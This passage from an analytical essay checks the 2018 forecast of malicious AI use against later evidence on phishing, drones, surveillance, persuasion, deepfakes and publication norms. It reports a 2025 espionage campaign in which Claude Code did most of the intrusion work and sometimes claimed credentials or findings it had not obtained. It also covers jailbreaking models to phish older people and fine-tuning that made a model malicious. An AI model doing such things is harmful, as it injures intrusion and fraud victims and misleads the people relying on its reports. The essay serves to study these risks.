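Czybik and colleagues gave the human side a better chance by having a senior researcher spend seven minutes on each of 100 people. Of the 99 who received an email, 24 clicked, more than twice the AI's rate. The AI consisted of small models that anyone can run on their own machines, and a stronger model might have matched the researcher's rate.

The AI's low price matters more than the gap between its results and the researcher's. At $0.03 an email, each click on the AI's emails cost about 30 cents, whereas each click on the researcher's took about half an hour of work. Brundage and colleagues had expected the cost of tailoring emails to collapse in this way, and it did even though the AI didn't write as well as a person.

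The gain from tailoring was probably smaller than the table suggests. Most recipients of generic emails were employees the researchers had found nothing about online, and they may differ from the rest. In smaller control groups of employees with public information, generic emails got between 3.3% and 7.6%. Tailoring still helped, but perhaps by a factor of two rather than nearly three.

It is uncertain whether criminals would do better or worse. BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, from an institute that took part in the study, suggests that the true effect is larger, because the models were simple and the employees had received security training and a warning. But the university had set its spam filter to let the emails through, whereas criminals' emails would have to get past it.

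People with the most material about them online were the least likely to click on the AI's tailored emails. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of how people judge phishing emails at work, explains that a message still has to fit the recipient's job and relationships, and that a wrong detail can expose it as fake.

Older people are a common target for fraud. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 clicked. They didn't send human-written emails for comparison, so the study shows that AI-written phishing can work, but not that it works better than phishing written by people.

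All these trials measured only whether the target clicked. A real thief still needs the victim to type in a password or send money, and then has to get the money out.

### AI-written phishing in the world

Outside the trials, the best available figures come from Hoxhunt, a company that trains employees to recognise phishing. AI-generated messages made up less than 5% of the attacks it observed for most of 2025, then peaked at 56% in December and fell slightly in early 2026, according to Expert Insights' *AI-Generated Phishing Surges As Attackers Shift Tactics, Hoxhunt Finds*. Hoxhunt has a commercial interest in the threat, and nobody can reliably tell from an email alone whether a machine wrote it. The jump might also partly reflect one large campaign or a change in how the company counts.

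If the figures are roughly right, the forecast was correct but early. AI-written phishing became common almost three years after the forecast period ended in about early 2023.

It is much harder to show that AI has increased the harm. Heiding and colleagues note that phishing reports to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023. By Hoxhunt's figures, AI still wrote few phishing messages in 2025, so the earlier growth must have had mostly other causes. The share of emails that AI writes is also a poor guide to damage. Czybik and colleagues cite an industry estimate that spear phishing accounts for 0.1% of phishing emails but 66% of data breaches. If criminals use AI mainly to produce generic messages in greater numbers, it could write half of all phishing emails without adding much harm, whereas a small number of good tailored emails would do more damage.

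### The espionage campaign of 2025

The most important evidence about automated hacking comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025 the company noticed suspicious use of its Claude models, which it later attributed with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, the group used Claude Code, a programming tool, against about 30 organisations, and Claude did 80–90% of the work. The targets included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them, according to Qasim's *AI misuse fears grow after Anthropic reports China-linked cyber campaign* (2025).

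Critics quickly attacked both Anthropic's claim and its motive. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the company of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that regulation would put an end to open models. LeCun had an interest of his own, since Meta published open models. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* also quotes a critic who complained that Anthropic had focused on what its AI could do for intruders and given defenders little.

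Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that other experts doubted how autonomous the operation was. The figure of 80–90% doesn't settle this. Claude could have done 90% of the work, taking 900 steps to its operators' 100, while the campaign still depended on the operators to choose the targets and decide which openings to pursue.

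In a passage quoted in Creative Collaboration's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Anthropic itself described a serious weakness in Claude, which sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check everything. This admission makes the charge of pure marketing less convincing, though a company could have other reasons to admit its product's faults. Models released after 2025 may make fewer of these errors.

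The campaign would confirm the 2018 forecast even if the sceptics were right about it. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports the view that Anthropic had played down the human role and had shown only that AI speeds up attacks, which professionals already knew. Brundage and colleagues predicted that effect, and they expected attackers to use AI "autonomously or in concert with humans". The campaign isn't evidence for their longer-term suggestion that software might outperform human hackers, since nobody compared Claude with a human team.

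A month before Anthropic noticed the campaign, OpenAI reported that its deliberately altered gpt-oss model couldn't break into any simulated network without hints. The spies used a different model and could supply hints themselves. A model's failure when tested alone is therefore weak evidence of what it could do for a competent hacker. Tests can also make a model look more dangerous than it is, for example if nobody is watching the simulated network for intruders.

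The campaign did harm, but outsiders can't tell how much, or whether the same spies would have succeeded without Claude. Announcements by AI companies also don't measure how common such attacks are. OpenAI has reported disrupting more than 40 malicious networks, and Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 covers dozens of groups. These numbers rise when misuse increases or when the companies get better at spotting it. They leave out attackers nobody caught, as well as cases where AI agents broke into systems without anyone telling them to, which are not misuse.

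The prediction about software flaws is the hardest of the four to judge. Companies were already using automated methods to find flaws in 2018, and the Grand Challenge had shown that a machine could find and exploit them by itself. By November 2025 Anthropic was citing evaluations in which the cyber abilities of AI models had doubled in six months, which supports the prediction about what AI would be able to do. But a flaw looks the same whether a person or a program found it, so it is seldom possible to tell from an attack how much AI contributed.

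### Attacks on AI systems

One kind of data poisoning had arguably happened before Brundage and colleagues wrote. According to Microsoft, hostile users deliberately corrupted its chatbot Tay in 2016 through what they taught it. These users attacked an AI but didn't use one to do it, so the case is consistent with the statement that nobody had documented an AI-based attack.

The later experiments on emergent misalignment, in which training on unsafe code made GPT-4o malicious, give stronger evidence that bad training data can do damage. But they don't show how often poisoning succeeds, because the researchers controlled the training, whereas a criminal would first have to get the bad data into somebody else's model. A shortage of known victims would be weak evidence that poisoning rarely succeeds, since a company that found poisoned data in its product would have little reason to announce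 it.

Many attackers now have less need for model extraction. In 2018, a criminal who wanted a company's best system might have had to copy it through its public interface. Since then, companies have released capable models that anyone can download. Czybik and colleagues sent thousands of tailored emails using only downloadable models, partly trained on examples written by OpenAI's closed GPT-4o, without needing to reconstruct GPT-4o itself. Extraction still matters to a rival company, a foreign government or anyone else who wants the abilities of a closed model that is well ahead of the open ones.

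### What defenders gained

A company that offers AI as an online service can watch for misuse and close the account, but it can't do this to somebody who runs a downloaded model at home. Anthropic could interrupt the espionage campaign because the attackers were using its own product, so defenders could observe an operation that they would normally see only from the victims' side. Brundage and colleagues had mentioned that cloud computing companies could exercise similar control if they could recognise the misuse.

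Language models can also detect phishing. Heiding and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones. It flagged 97.25% of the phishing emails and none of the legitimate ones, but with so few legitimate emails, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 15%. Even a much lower rate could be a nuisance. If an office received 10,000 legitimate emails and 100 phishing emails a day, a model with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag 100 legitimate emails alongside about 97 phishing emails.

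Ordinary email filters block more than the trials suggest. When Heiding and colleagues were choosing a spam email for their control group, many mail programs blocked their first choices, and the researchers had to keep rewriting the message until it got through.

Automated discovery of flaws should help defenders most, because a company that finds a flaw first can repair it for every customer. In 2016 DARPA cited analysts' estimates that finding and patching a flaw took ten months on average, and it wanted the machines in its contest to do both in seconds. Walker hoped that automation would eventually give defenders "a chance at a fair fight".

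Only people who install the repairs benefit. In another story by Brundage and colleagues, large companies and some governments use AI to secure their systems, and a year or two later criminal gangs adopt the same methods. Up-to-date computers mostly resist the resulting ransomware, but it infects hundreds of millions of older phones, laptops and household devices, and the emergency countermeasures then wreck millions more.

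Attackers can also target AI defences. By 2018 researchers had trained software to disguise malicious programs so that antivirus products missed them, and attackers can buy those products to practise on. Brundage and colleagues wrote that defenders had given relatively little attention to attackers who anticipate AI defences.

People remain difficult to protect, as forecast in 2018. Earlier training exercises with generic phishing at the German university had click rates of 5.3% and 7.0%, compared with about 4% in the new trial. Czybik and colleagues think employees may have learned to recognise such messages, although holidays and inactive accounts could also explain the fall. The tailored emails still had a click rate of 10%. BIFOLD recommends adding personalised examples to the training and making it harder to link public information to an email address. It also advises organisations to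 assume they will lose some accounts and to limit what an intruder can do with one.

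## The 2018 forecast for physical security

In 2018 nobody had documented a cyberattack that used AI, but armed groups were already attacking people with drones. The Islamic State had dropped grenades from cheap commercial quadcopters, as Goxho (2026) recalls in a policy brief, and Hamas had used drones too. Human pilots flew these drones. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that the danger existed without AI, and asked how much worse it might get once software took over more of the pilots' work.

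They described five kinds of attack, which they offered as plausible rather than certain:

- Terrorists turn commercial drones or self-driving vehicles into weapons.
- Automation gives unskilled people abilities that used to take training. A rifle that aims itself, for example, makes a poor shot into a long-range sniper.
- One person launches many armed drones at once.
- Robots form a swarm, coordinating among themselves at machine speed to watch a large area and attack quickly.
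- Robots attack long after their owner has left, even where no radio signal can reach them.

They also expected attackers to subvert other people's machines, for instance by hacking a service robot inside a building or making self-driving cars crash.

### A cleaning robot kills a minister

One of the 2018 scenarios is written as an interim police report from Berlin. Late one night, a cleaning robot enters a ministry's underground car park. It is the same brand as the ministry's own robots, and when two of those come past on their rounds, it follows them into a service lift and parks beside them in the utility room. On the day of the attack, it collects litter and sweeps corridors until it detects the finance minister. It then heads straight for her, and a hidden bomb explodes when it gets close, killing her and wounding people nearby.

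| Step | What the killer needs | Property of AI involved |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the robot | A machine on general sale that can carry a bomb | Dual use |
| Getting it inside | Software that can navigate and follow other robots | Anonymity and distance |
| Blending in | The robot's normal cleaning software | Dual use |
| Finding the minister | Face recognition, which anyone can download | Rapid diffusion |
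| Setting off the bomb | A proximity trigger | None |

The plot doesn't require superhuman ability, since an assassin dressed as a cleaner could have carried it out, though probably not without getting caught. A single murder doesn't require scalability either, but the killer could copy the software onto 50 robots and give each a different target's photograph. The plot also depends on nobody at the ministry counting the robots, a lapse that has little to do with AI. Brundage and colleagues mention some evidence that people trust mobile robots too readily.

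### Why attackers would have the advantage

Brundage and colleagues expected attack to outpace defence for a time, mainly because attack was cheaper. Drones were cheap and common, with more than 670,000 registered in the United States by 2017. Free software could already detect faces, plan routes and coordinate groups of robots. Together, the drones and software would let a small group hit a precise target from far away, which had once required a cruise missile.

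Defenders needed radar, lasers, nets or reinforced buildings, and often people to operate them. Airports and military bases could afford these defences, but they were too expensive for crowded streets. Physical security had no equivalent of a shared spam filter, because an attack could happen anywhere, including in countries with little money for defence.

Shooting down a civilian drone with conventional weapons typically costs far more than the drone, according to DIIS's *Non-state armed groups in the sky*, but defence can still be worth the money because of what the drone would destroy. In *AI-Enabled Purple Teaming for Counter-Drone Security in Sahel*, Lyammouri and Milnes (2026) studied armed groups around Lake Chad and in the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara. They estimated that an integrated defence system for a gold mine would cost about $4 million over five years. An attacker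 could buy 8,000 drones for that at an illustrative $500 each. But in their simulation, an undefended mine loses about $30 million a year.

Pipelines are harder to protect because the same equipment can guard the pump stations and the terminal but leaves hundreds of kilometres of pipe between them unprotected. In the simulation, it prevents only about half the losses.

### Where governments could intervene

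*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) considered where someone could make attacks harder. The most promising point was probably the manufacturer, because the Chinese company DJI had about 70% of the world market for consumer drones. A government could require a few large firms to make their products harder to hack or alter. Brundage and colleagues warned that this might stop working if the market became less concentrated.

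Shops could restrict sales of potentially lethal drones, much as they do with guns. Many countries already required owners to register their drones, and some drones had software that kept them out of no-fly zones such as airports. A drone also needs a payload to do much damage. Developed countries had reasonably effective controls on explosives, so the killer in the Berlin story would have taken a bigger risk getting the bomb than buying the robot with cash.

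These measures work best against a lone attacker in a peaceful country who buys a finished drone and has no explosives. They are much weaker in a war, where armed groups may have explosives and be able to replace a drone's no-fly software with their own. The Azawad Liberation Front (FLA), a rebel group in northern Mali, attaches anti-tank warheads to drones that cost a few hundred dollars. Lyammouri and Milnes note that such warheads are widely available in the region.

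Controls on supply may still be useful against organised crime. Small Wars Journal's *Cartel Drone Operations & Related Supply Chains* (2026) reports on work by NCITE, an American centre for research on terrorism. Its researchers argue that detecting and shooting down drones is not enough, because Mexican cartels treat drones as commodities. The researchers are trying to identify where the cartels depend on commercial markets, logistics and technical expertise, an approach close to what Brundage and colleagues had in mind.

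### Counting the attacks

The first prediction came true within the five years the forecast covered. The number of non-state groups that had carried out at least one drone attack rose from six to 91 between 2018 and 2023, according to Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict*.

*How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 90% of non-state drone attacks happen in the Middle East and North Africa. Lyammouri and Milnes found 245 incidents in seven African countries between September 2023 and July 2026. NCITE counted 221 in Mexico from 2021 to 2025, according to Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Weaponized Drone Attacks Attributed to Mexican Drug Cartels* (2026). Only 27 of the Mexican attacks were fatal, and they killed 77 people in all.

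These figures are inexact. Armament Research Services' *Mexican Drug Cartel Use of UAV-delivered Munitions* gives 260 attacks in Mexico in 2023, more than NCITE found in five years. For Colombia in 2025, The Guardian reports 149 attacks according to ACLED, an organisation that records political violence, and 333 according to the defence ministry. Both counts rose steeply from the year before, ACLED's from 38 and the ministry's from 61.

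Part of the disagreement may come from how people define an attack. ACLED's (2026) category for air and drone strikes covers only those that happen without any other fighting, so it may record a grenade dropped from a drone during a gun battle under another category.

### Who was flying the drones

ACLED puts piloted drones, autonomous drones and aircraft in one category, so its data can't show how many attacks were autonomous. Descriptions of the attacks suggest that very few were. In Mexico, cartels mostly use small commercial drones to drop explosives. The Jalisco cartel has also used first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies into the target by camera, and has experimented with drones that a pilot controls through a fibre-optic cable.

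In Africa, Lyammouri and Milnes classify attacks by operator skill. They estimate that beginners flew about 71% of them in 2024 and 43% in 2025. They describe FLA footage in which operators adjust a "lock" on a target as it runs for cover. They attribute this to skill, though it could mean that tracking software helped.

A drone without a pilot does not necessarily choose its own target. Some long-range drones, such as the Iranian-designed Shahed, can fly to coordinates that a person entered before launch. Under the 2015 open letter's definition, these drones are closer to cruise missiles than to autonomous weapons.

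The attack most like the predicted swarm came on 11 March 2026, when the FLA sent about 25 drones in two waves against an army camp at Gao airport in Mali. A Russian air-defence system reportedly shot down 12, and satellite images taken the next day showed no major damage. Lyammouri and Milnes call this a swarm, as the press did, but point out that it doesn't meet NATO's definition, which requires the drones to be autonomous and to communicate in flight.

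According to a journalist's post that Lyammouri and Milnes cite, 18 pilots flew the 25 drones. The drones came in two waves, so no pilot needed to control more than one at a time. Lyammouri and Milnes estimate that the pilots had a wider team of about 54 people behind them, or roughly two people per drone, whereas Brundage and colleagues had imagined one person with many drones.

The prediction about unskilled attackers has been a little more accurate. Modern quadcopters stabilise themselves, so a beginner can learn to drop a bomb from one fairly quickly. Lyammouri and Milnes think JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, needed about three months to prepare its first such attack in 2023. But they estimate that the pilots at Gao needed about 8,600 hours of training in total, or nearly 480 hours each. This estimate is rough because it adjusts Ukrainian training data for local conditions. Goxho reports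 that Ukrainian specialists are training FLA fighters to use fibre-optic drones.

Armed groups may not rely on pilots for much longer. Lyammouri and Milnes think a shortage of drones, more than a lack of ability, keeps the Sahel's groups from doing greater damage. JNIM carries out the most attacks and mostly drops bombs, which lets it reuse its drones. Cheap terminal guidance modules like Ukraine's would make each drone more effective, so a group with few drones has a good reason to want the modules.

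The forecast that defence would lag behind was correct, and perhaps too optimistic. Counter-drone systems engaged the attackers in only ten of the 245 African incidents. Brundage and colleagues had expected heavily guarded places such as military bases to be the exception, yet attackers struck bases, militia camps and other fixed positions in 69% of the incidents. In January 2026 Islamic State fighters attacked Niger's main military airfield with mortars, motorcycles and drones, and there is no record of a counter-drone system engaging the drones. Sources disagree about whether the drones dropped explosives or only scouted.

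### Subverted cars and robots

The evidence that attackers could subvert vehicles comes mainly from research. Brundage and colleagues cite a case in which hackers stopped a Jeep on a busy highway, and later learned to make it accelerate and to take over its steering. The hackers broke into the car's computers, which isn't necessary with an adversarial example such as the stickers on a stop sign that Otjacques described.

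Criminals probably fool self-driving cars or hack robots to hurt people rarely, if at all. Someone who puts stickers on a road sign can't choose who will crash, or be sure that anyone will, and makes no money from it. A terrorist who wants to run people over can drive a van, and a killer could buy a drone more easily than hack a cleaning robot. Still, a lack of known cases would be weak evidence that such attacks are rare, since investigators might mistake a successful attack on a self-driving car for an ordinary software fault.

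The worry that thousands of identical cars could fail together applies more to hacking than to stickers on road signs. An altered sign affects only the cars that pass it, but an intruder who controlled the manufacturer's servers might reach every car the company had sold.

### Biological weapons

None of the 2018 scenarios involves AI helping someone make a biological weapon. Brundage and colleagues mention biology mainly as a field with long experience of dual-use research, from which AI researchers could learn. By 2026, biological weapons had become among the most prominent concerns about AI misuse, and developers were testing for the danger before releasing a model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

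## The 2018 forecast for political security

Brundage and colleagues expected AI to threaten a society's ability to discuss public matters truthfully and freely, and to carry out just policies by legitimate means. The three main threats were that a government could afford to watch everyone, a propagandist could send each voter a different message, and a forger could make realistic video or audio of a politician saying something appalling.

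Brundage and colleagues also described less familiar threats, such as "denial-of-information" attacks, in which software floods a channel with so much false or distracting material that people struggle to find real information. Software might also map a social network to find its most influential members, whom someone could then bribe or mislead. Once people know that convincing forgeries exist, a guilty person can dismiss a genuine recording as fake.

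### Governments as attackers

The 2018 definition of malicious use is written from the victim's point of view and includes use by states. Excluding governments would have been odd anyway, because they hold the most data about people and have the power to arrest them.

Brundage and colleagues expected authoritarian governments to gain most. Many already collected data on most of their citizens but found it too expensive to use, so cheaper analysis would remove that obstacle. They can also filter what people see, or order companies to do so. They may even benefit if nobody trusts anything, because the truth can then become whatever they claim. Democratic governments may have less legal power to filter information, but companies have the same tools. For a week in January 2012, for example, Facebook altered the news feeds of more than half a million users to change the emotional content of what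 those users posted, with modest success.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) acknowledged that new technology doesn't always favour rulers. Social media had helped protesters in Egypt and Ukraine reach sympathisers abroad. But protesters with chatbots still lack the street cameras and police forces that governments have.

Malice is harder to define in politics than elsewhere. Almost everybody agrees that bombing a market is harmful, but political opponents disagree about which claims are truthful and which policies are just. The 2018 report mentions Google's plan to rank two Russian state news outlets, Russia Today and Sputnik, lower in its results. Google could call this a defence against propaganda, while Russia could call it censorship. Brundage and colleagues left open what people would have to settle to tell benign uses from malicious ones, listing it among their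 research questions.

Judging the method rather than the cause helps a little. Someone can condemn a government for jailing peaceful critics without deciding whether the critics are right. That is still a political judgement, but people who disagree about most other things can share it.

### Watching everyone

The argument about surveillance rests mostly on how many people it takes to watch the video. In an invented example, a city has 10,000 cameras, which record 240,000 hours of video a day. Watching all of it would take 30,000 people working eight-hour shifts. If software picked out one hour in every thousand for a person to check, 30 people would be enough. Brundage and colleagues had this division of labour in mind, with software finding the important clips and human agents looking at them.

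Cheap surveillance can still flag mostly innocent people. In the 2018 story about Avinash, the angry office worker, a policeman tells him that he can't argue with "99.9% accuracy". Suppose that 1,000 people in a city of 10 million are planning violence, and the system classifies 99.9% of both them and everyone else correctly. It flags 999 of the people planning violence and about 10,000 peaceful ones, so about ten out of eleven suspects are innocent. This would be a serious problem for a government that has to justify its arrests in court, but one that wants to frighten people might not mind, which is another reason to expect authoritarian governments to gain most.

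One of the best-documented cases is from Russia. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a prosecuted protester. Police found pictures of him online and arrested him in the metro days later. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. It accepted that the police had used facial recognition, partly because nothing else explained how they had found him so quickly.

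More recent evidence is harder to assess. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts whose users were working on a tool to monitor social media for protests in the West. The users claimed in what looked like sales material that the tool sent reports to Chinese security services, so the claim is weak evidence of what the tool could do.

Both cases fit the forecast, but they don't show that any government can yet watch everyone, or that people protest less because of AI. The effect of surveillance may be the hardest of the three to measure, because governments seldom publish how they find dissidents, and people who keep quiet out of fear leave no record.

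### AI against debaters and canvassers

The forecast about persuasion is much easier to test. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. The researchers are mainly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the change in agreement compared with that group.

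| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000. For the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

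The AI seems to have won largely by writing more. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did. People's sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to how much of the partner's writing was inaccurate.

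"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" forecast software that would study a person's online profile and find the right message at the right moment. Hackenburg and colleagues instead told their AI to provide information, and it tailored its case only by answering objections. A propagandist may therefore need less personal data than the forecast suggested, but does need people willing to read long messages.

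In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person, and canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased them by 6.6 pence. So AI can change what people do as well as what they say in surveys, at least when the stakes are small.

### From opinions to votes

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was too small to detect, and so was any effect on a new decision about donating.

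None of these experiments measured votes. Someone who agrees a little more with a policy may still prefer the same candidate, and someone who changes preference may not vote. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated. Conversations packed with information, the kind that changed opinions most, were also less effective at getting people to act.

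A campaign also has to get voters to talk to its AI. The people in the experiments were paid to take part, but most voters can end the conversation whenever they like. Suppose that 2% of a million voters have a long conversation with the AI, and that one in 50 of them votes differently as a result. That changes 400 votes, which shifts the gap between two candidates by at most 800. If half the electorate had such conversations, the same rate would change 10,000 votes. These numbers are invented, but they show why how many voters the AI reaches can matter more than how persuasive it is.

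Campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. I don't think anyone has shown that this changed the result of an election. It could plausibly do so in a very close one, but that would be hard to prove.

### Deepfakes in elections

Deepfakes are realistic video, audio or images fabricated with AI. They first spread on Reddit in late 2017, while Brundage and colleagues were writing. Before the many national elections of 2024, commentators predicted a "deepfake deluge". *Generative Propaganda* (2025) concludes that the use of AI to make voters believe in events that never happened was more limited than researchers had expected, with important exceptions.

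Raza (2026), in *The Deepfakes We Missed*, argues that researchers had prepared for a threat that did not arrive. Raza found no documented case in 2024 of a deepfake video deciding an election. The best candidate for a deepfake that affected an election was a fake audio recording of the Slovak politician Michal Šimečka, which spread in September 2023 during the official campaign silence before the vote. His party lost, but it might have lost anyway.

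This is partly because most political deepfakes don't try to fool anyone. In *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025) studied a database of them, with particular attention to the 2024 American presidential election. Many were satire, and many others flattered a candidate. Realistic attacks on someone's reputation were rare.

*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) likewise found that most deepfakes had few viewers. The accounts that posted the most tended to have small followings. But highly realistic fabricated images, though rare, drew more engagement than most other types of political deepfake. Average viewership is therefore a poor measure of the danger from one convincing forgery released at the right time.

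By 2026 American campaigns were paying for deepfakes openly. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimated spending on AI-generated advertisements at $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle (The Standard, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections*) and at least $187 million for the 2026 midterms (KPBS, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, 2026). Both figures are uncertain because many advertisements don't disclose that they use AI. The total also includes harmless uses, such as improving the picture, which researchers from the project describe in Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026).

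More than 90% of the $187 million supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists from both parties told KPBS that the advertisements had not been memorable or pivotal. This was a judgement rather than a measurement, since a candidate can lose despite an effective advertisement and nobody knows how the same races would have gone without the advertisements. Before the election, strategists and experts had thought such advertisements appeared effective, according to The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns*.

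For one of these advertisements, Senate Republicans' campaign committee made a realistic video of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, appearing to read aloud social media posts he had written years earlier. The fake Talarico also adds "So true". A small label identifies the video as AI-generated. The committee defended it as Talarico's own words, while his campaign accused opponents of misleading Texans. In Georgia, a Republican candidate's campaign went further and had a fake Senator Jon Ossoff remark that he had only seen a farm on Instagram. Brundage and colleagues had imagined fabricated videos of leaders making inflammatory comments, but their definition of malicious use leaves unclear whether a labelled attack by a lawful campaign compromises anyone's security.

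### Noise and denial

After immigration agents shot and killed Renee Nicole Good and Alex Pretti in Minneapolis, fabricated images and clips spread widely on social media within hours. Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* reports that one fake showed Good driving into the agent who shot her. News media and at least one American lawmaker circulated another, which showed Pretti on his knees with a pistol to his head.

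The result looks much like the "denial-of-information" attack in the 2018 forecast, because people looking for real footage had to sort it from the fakes. It's less clear that anyone intended an attack. Thousands of people who each want attention can fill a channel with rubbish without planning to, and some who shared the fakes presumably believed them.

The idea that guilty people could deny real recordings has limited experimental support. Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested it in *The Liar's Dividend* (2025), with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals and then read a politician's false claim that the story was fake. The claim restored some support for the politician when participants had read about the scandal, but it mostly failed when they had seen a video. The researchers ran these surveys before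 convincing fake video became easy to make, so such denials may work better now.

### Fraud and sexual deepfakes

The clearest harm from fabricated media has been to private individuals. Brundage and colleagues foresaw some of it, mentioning that software could imitate voices and that a swindler might eventually impersonate someone in a video call. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25 million after a video call in which every other participant was fake.

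The FBI counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report on 2025. It received 22,364 complaints with losses of $893 million, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). That was about 4% of the nearly $21 billion that Americans reported losing to cybercrime. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of the AI-related losses to investment fraud. AARP, an American organisation for older people, puts older adults' share at $352 million.

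These figures cover every use of AI that victims reported, including fake profiles and documents, so the losses from cloned voices alone must be smaller. But the FBI thinks its total may be too low. A grandmother who sends money to a caller with her grandson's voice may never learn that software produced the voice.

Sexual deepfakes cause harm that can't be measured in money. In August 2024 an outbreak in South Korea involved more than 500 schools and thousands of victims, and over 80% of the suspects police identified were minors. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove images of child sexual abuse, found 13 AI-generated videos of such abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025, according to Raza. Better detection could explain some of that rise, but probably not most of it.

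The 2018 report discussed sexual deepfakes in one paragraph. It treated the face-swapped pornography on Reddit mainly as an early sign that people might stop believing what they see, and noted that the forums clearly labelled the videos as fictitious. Such labels may protect voters from deception, but they do little for a schoolgirl whose classmates are passing round a fake picture of her, because she is harmed even if they all know it is fake.

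Researchers who build deepfake detectors concentrated on politicians and celebrities too. Raza classified 389 papers on detecting particular kinds of deepfake and found that 276 dealt with video of public figures and only one with sexual images that people make of their peers. The search turned up few papers from security conferences, so the true gap may be smaller. Neglect only partly explains the gap, because the law prevents researchers from collecting abuse images to train a detector, while anyone can collect clips of a president.

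## Whether research on harmful AI should be published

Publishing a deepfake detector helps websites catch forgeries, but forgers can also use it to check their work before posting it. Most research on harmful AI has this problem, as do lists of possible attacks. In 2016, Pistono and Yampolskiy thought researchers had published too little about malevolent AI and that secrecy was the greater danger. Two years later, Brundage and colleagues, including Yampolskiy, treated the field's habit of sharing nearly everything as a risk.

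### Two early answers

Pistono and Yampolskiy took computer security, where researchers publish attacks, as their model. They argued against closed software, pointing out that intelligence agencies had tampered with closed products, sometimes without the makers' knowledge. But they also wanted solutions to be published before any dangerous source code. Under that rule, the code would stay secret permanently if a problem had no solution, so their position is less open than their criticism of secrecy suggests.

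Brundage and colleagues acknowledged that openness helped AI researchers build on each other's work. When people did hold a result back, they usually wanted to stop a rival from getting there first, not to protect the public. The 2018 report suggested three alternatives for further study:

- **Risk assessment before publication.** Researchers would consider what other people could do with a result, then decide how much to release. They might describe the idea, add an outline of the program, or provide the trained model with a tutorial. Each step reduces the skill that a user needs. Software that imitates a chosen person's voice was an example of something that might be too risky to release in full.
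- **Access through a central provider.** A company would run the model on its own computers and let customers use it under terms that forbid misuse. Customers would never receive the code, though model extraction might let some of them copy the model.
- **Sharing among trusted groups.** Researchers would give dangerous results only to organisations that had good security or agreed to random inspections. Companies already exchanged information about cyberattacks in a similar way.

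Brundage and colleagues also imagined an institution that would hold back a paper until safeguards existed, while protecting its authors' claim to have been first. Otherwise, researchers who waited for safeguards could lose credit to someone who published without them.

They too took computer security as their model, but drew on a different practice. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells the maker first and waits for a fix before telling anyone else.

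### The security analogy, premise by premise

The case for publishing attacks depends on four premises: defenders will read the work, a fix exists, they can apply it quickly, and attackers would have found the flaw anyway. All four are often true of a software bug, but they are less reliable for a study of how to make a virus more dangerous or a method of making an AI model harmful.

| Premise | Software bug | Virus study | Method of making a model harmful |
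|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders read the work | Usually, since the maker wants to know | Yes, but they may be unable to act on it | Developers do, but most potential victims don't |
| A fix exists | Usually | For some viruses | For some methods |
| They can apply it quickly | Often by automatic update | Rarely, since people need treating one by one | On the company's own computers, but not on downloaded copies |
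| Attackers would find it anyway | Often | Less often, since it takes rare skills | Often, if the method is simple |

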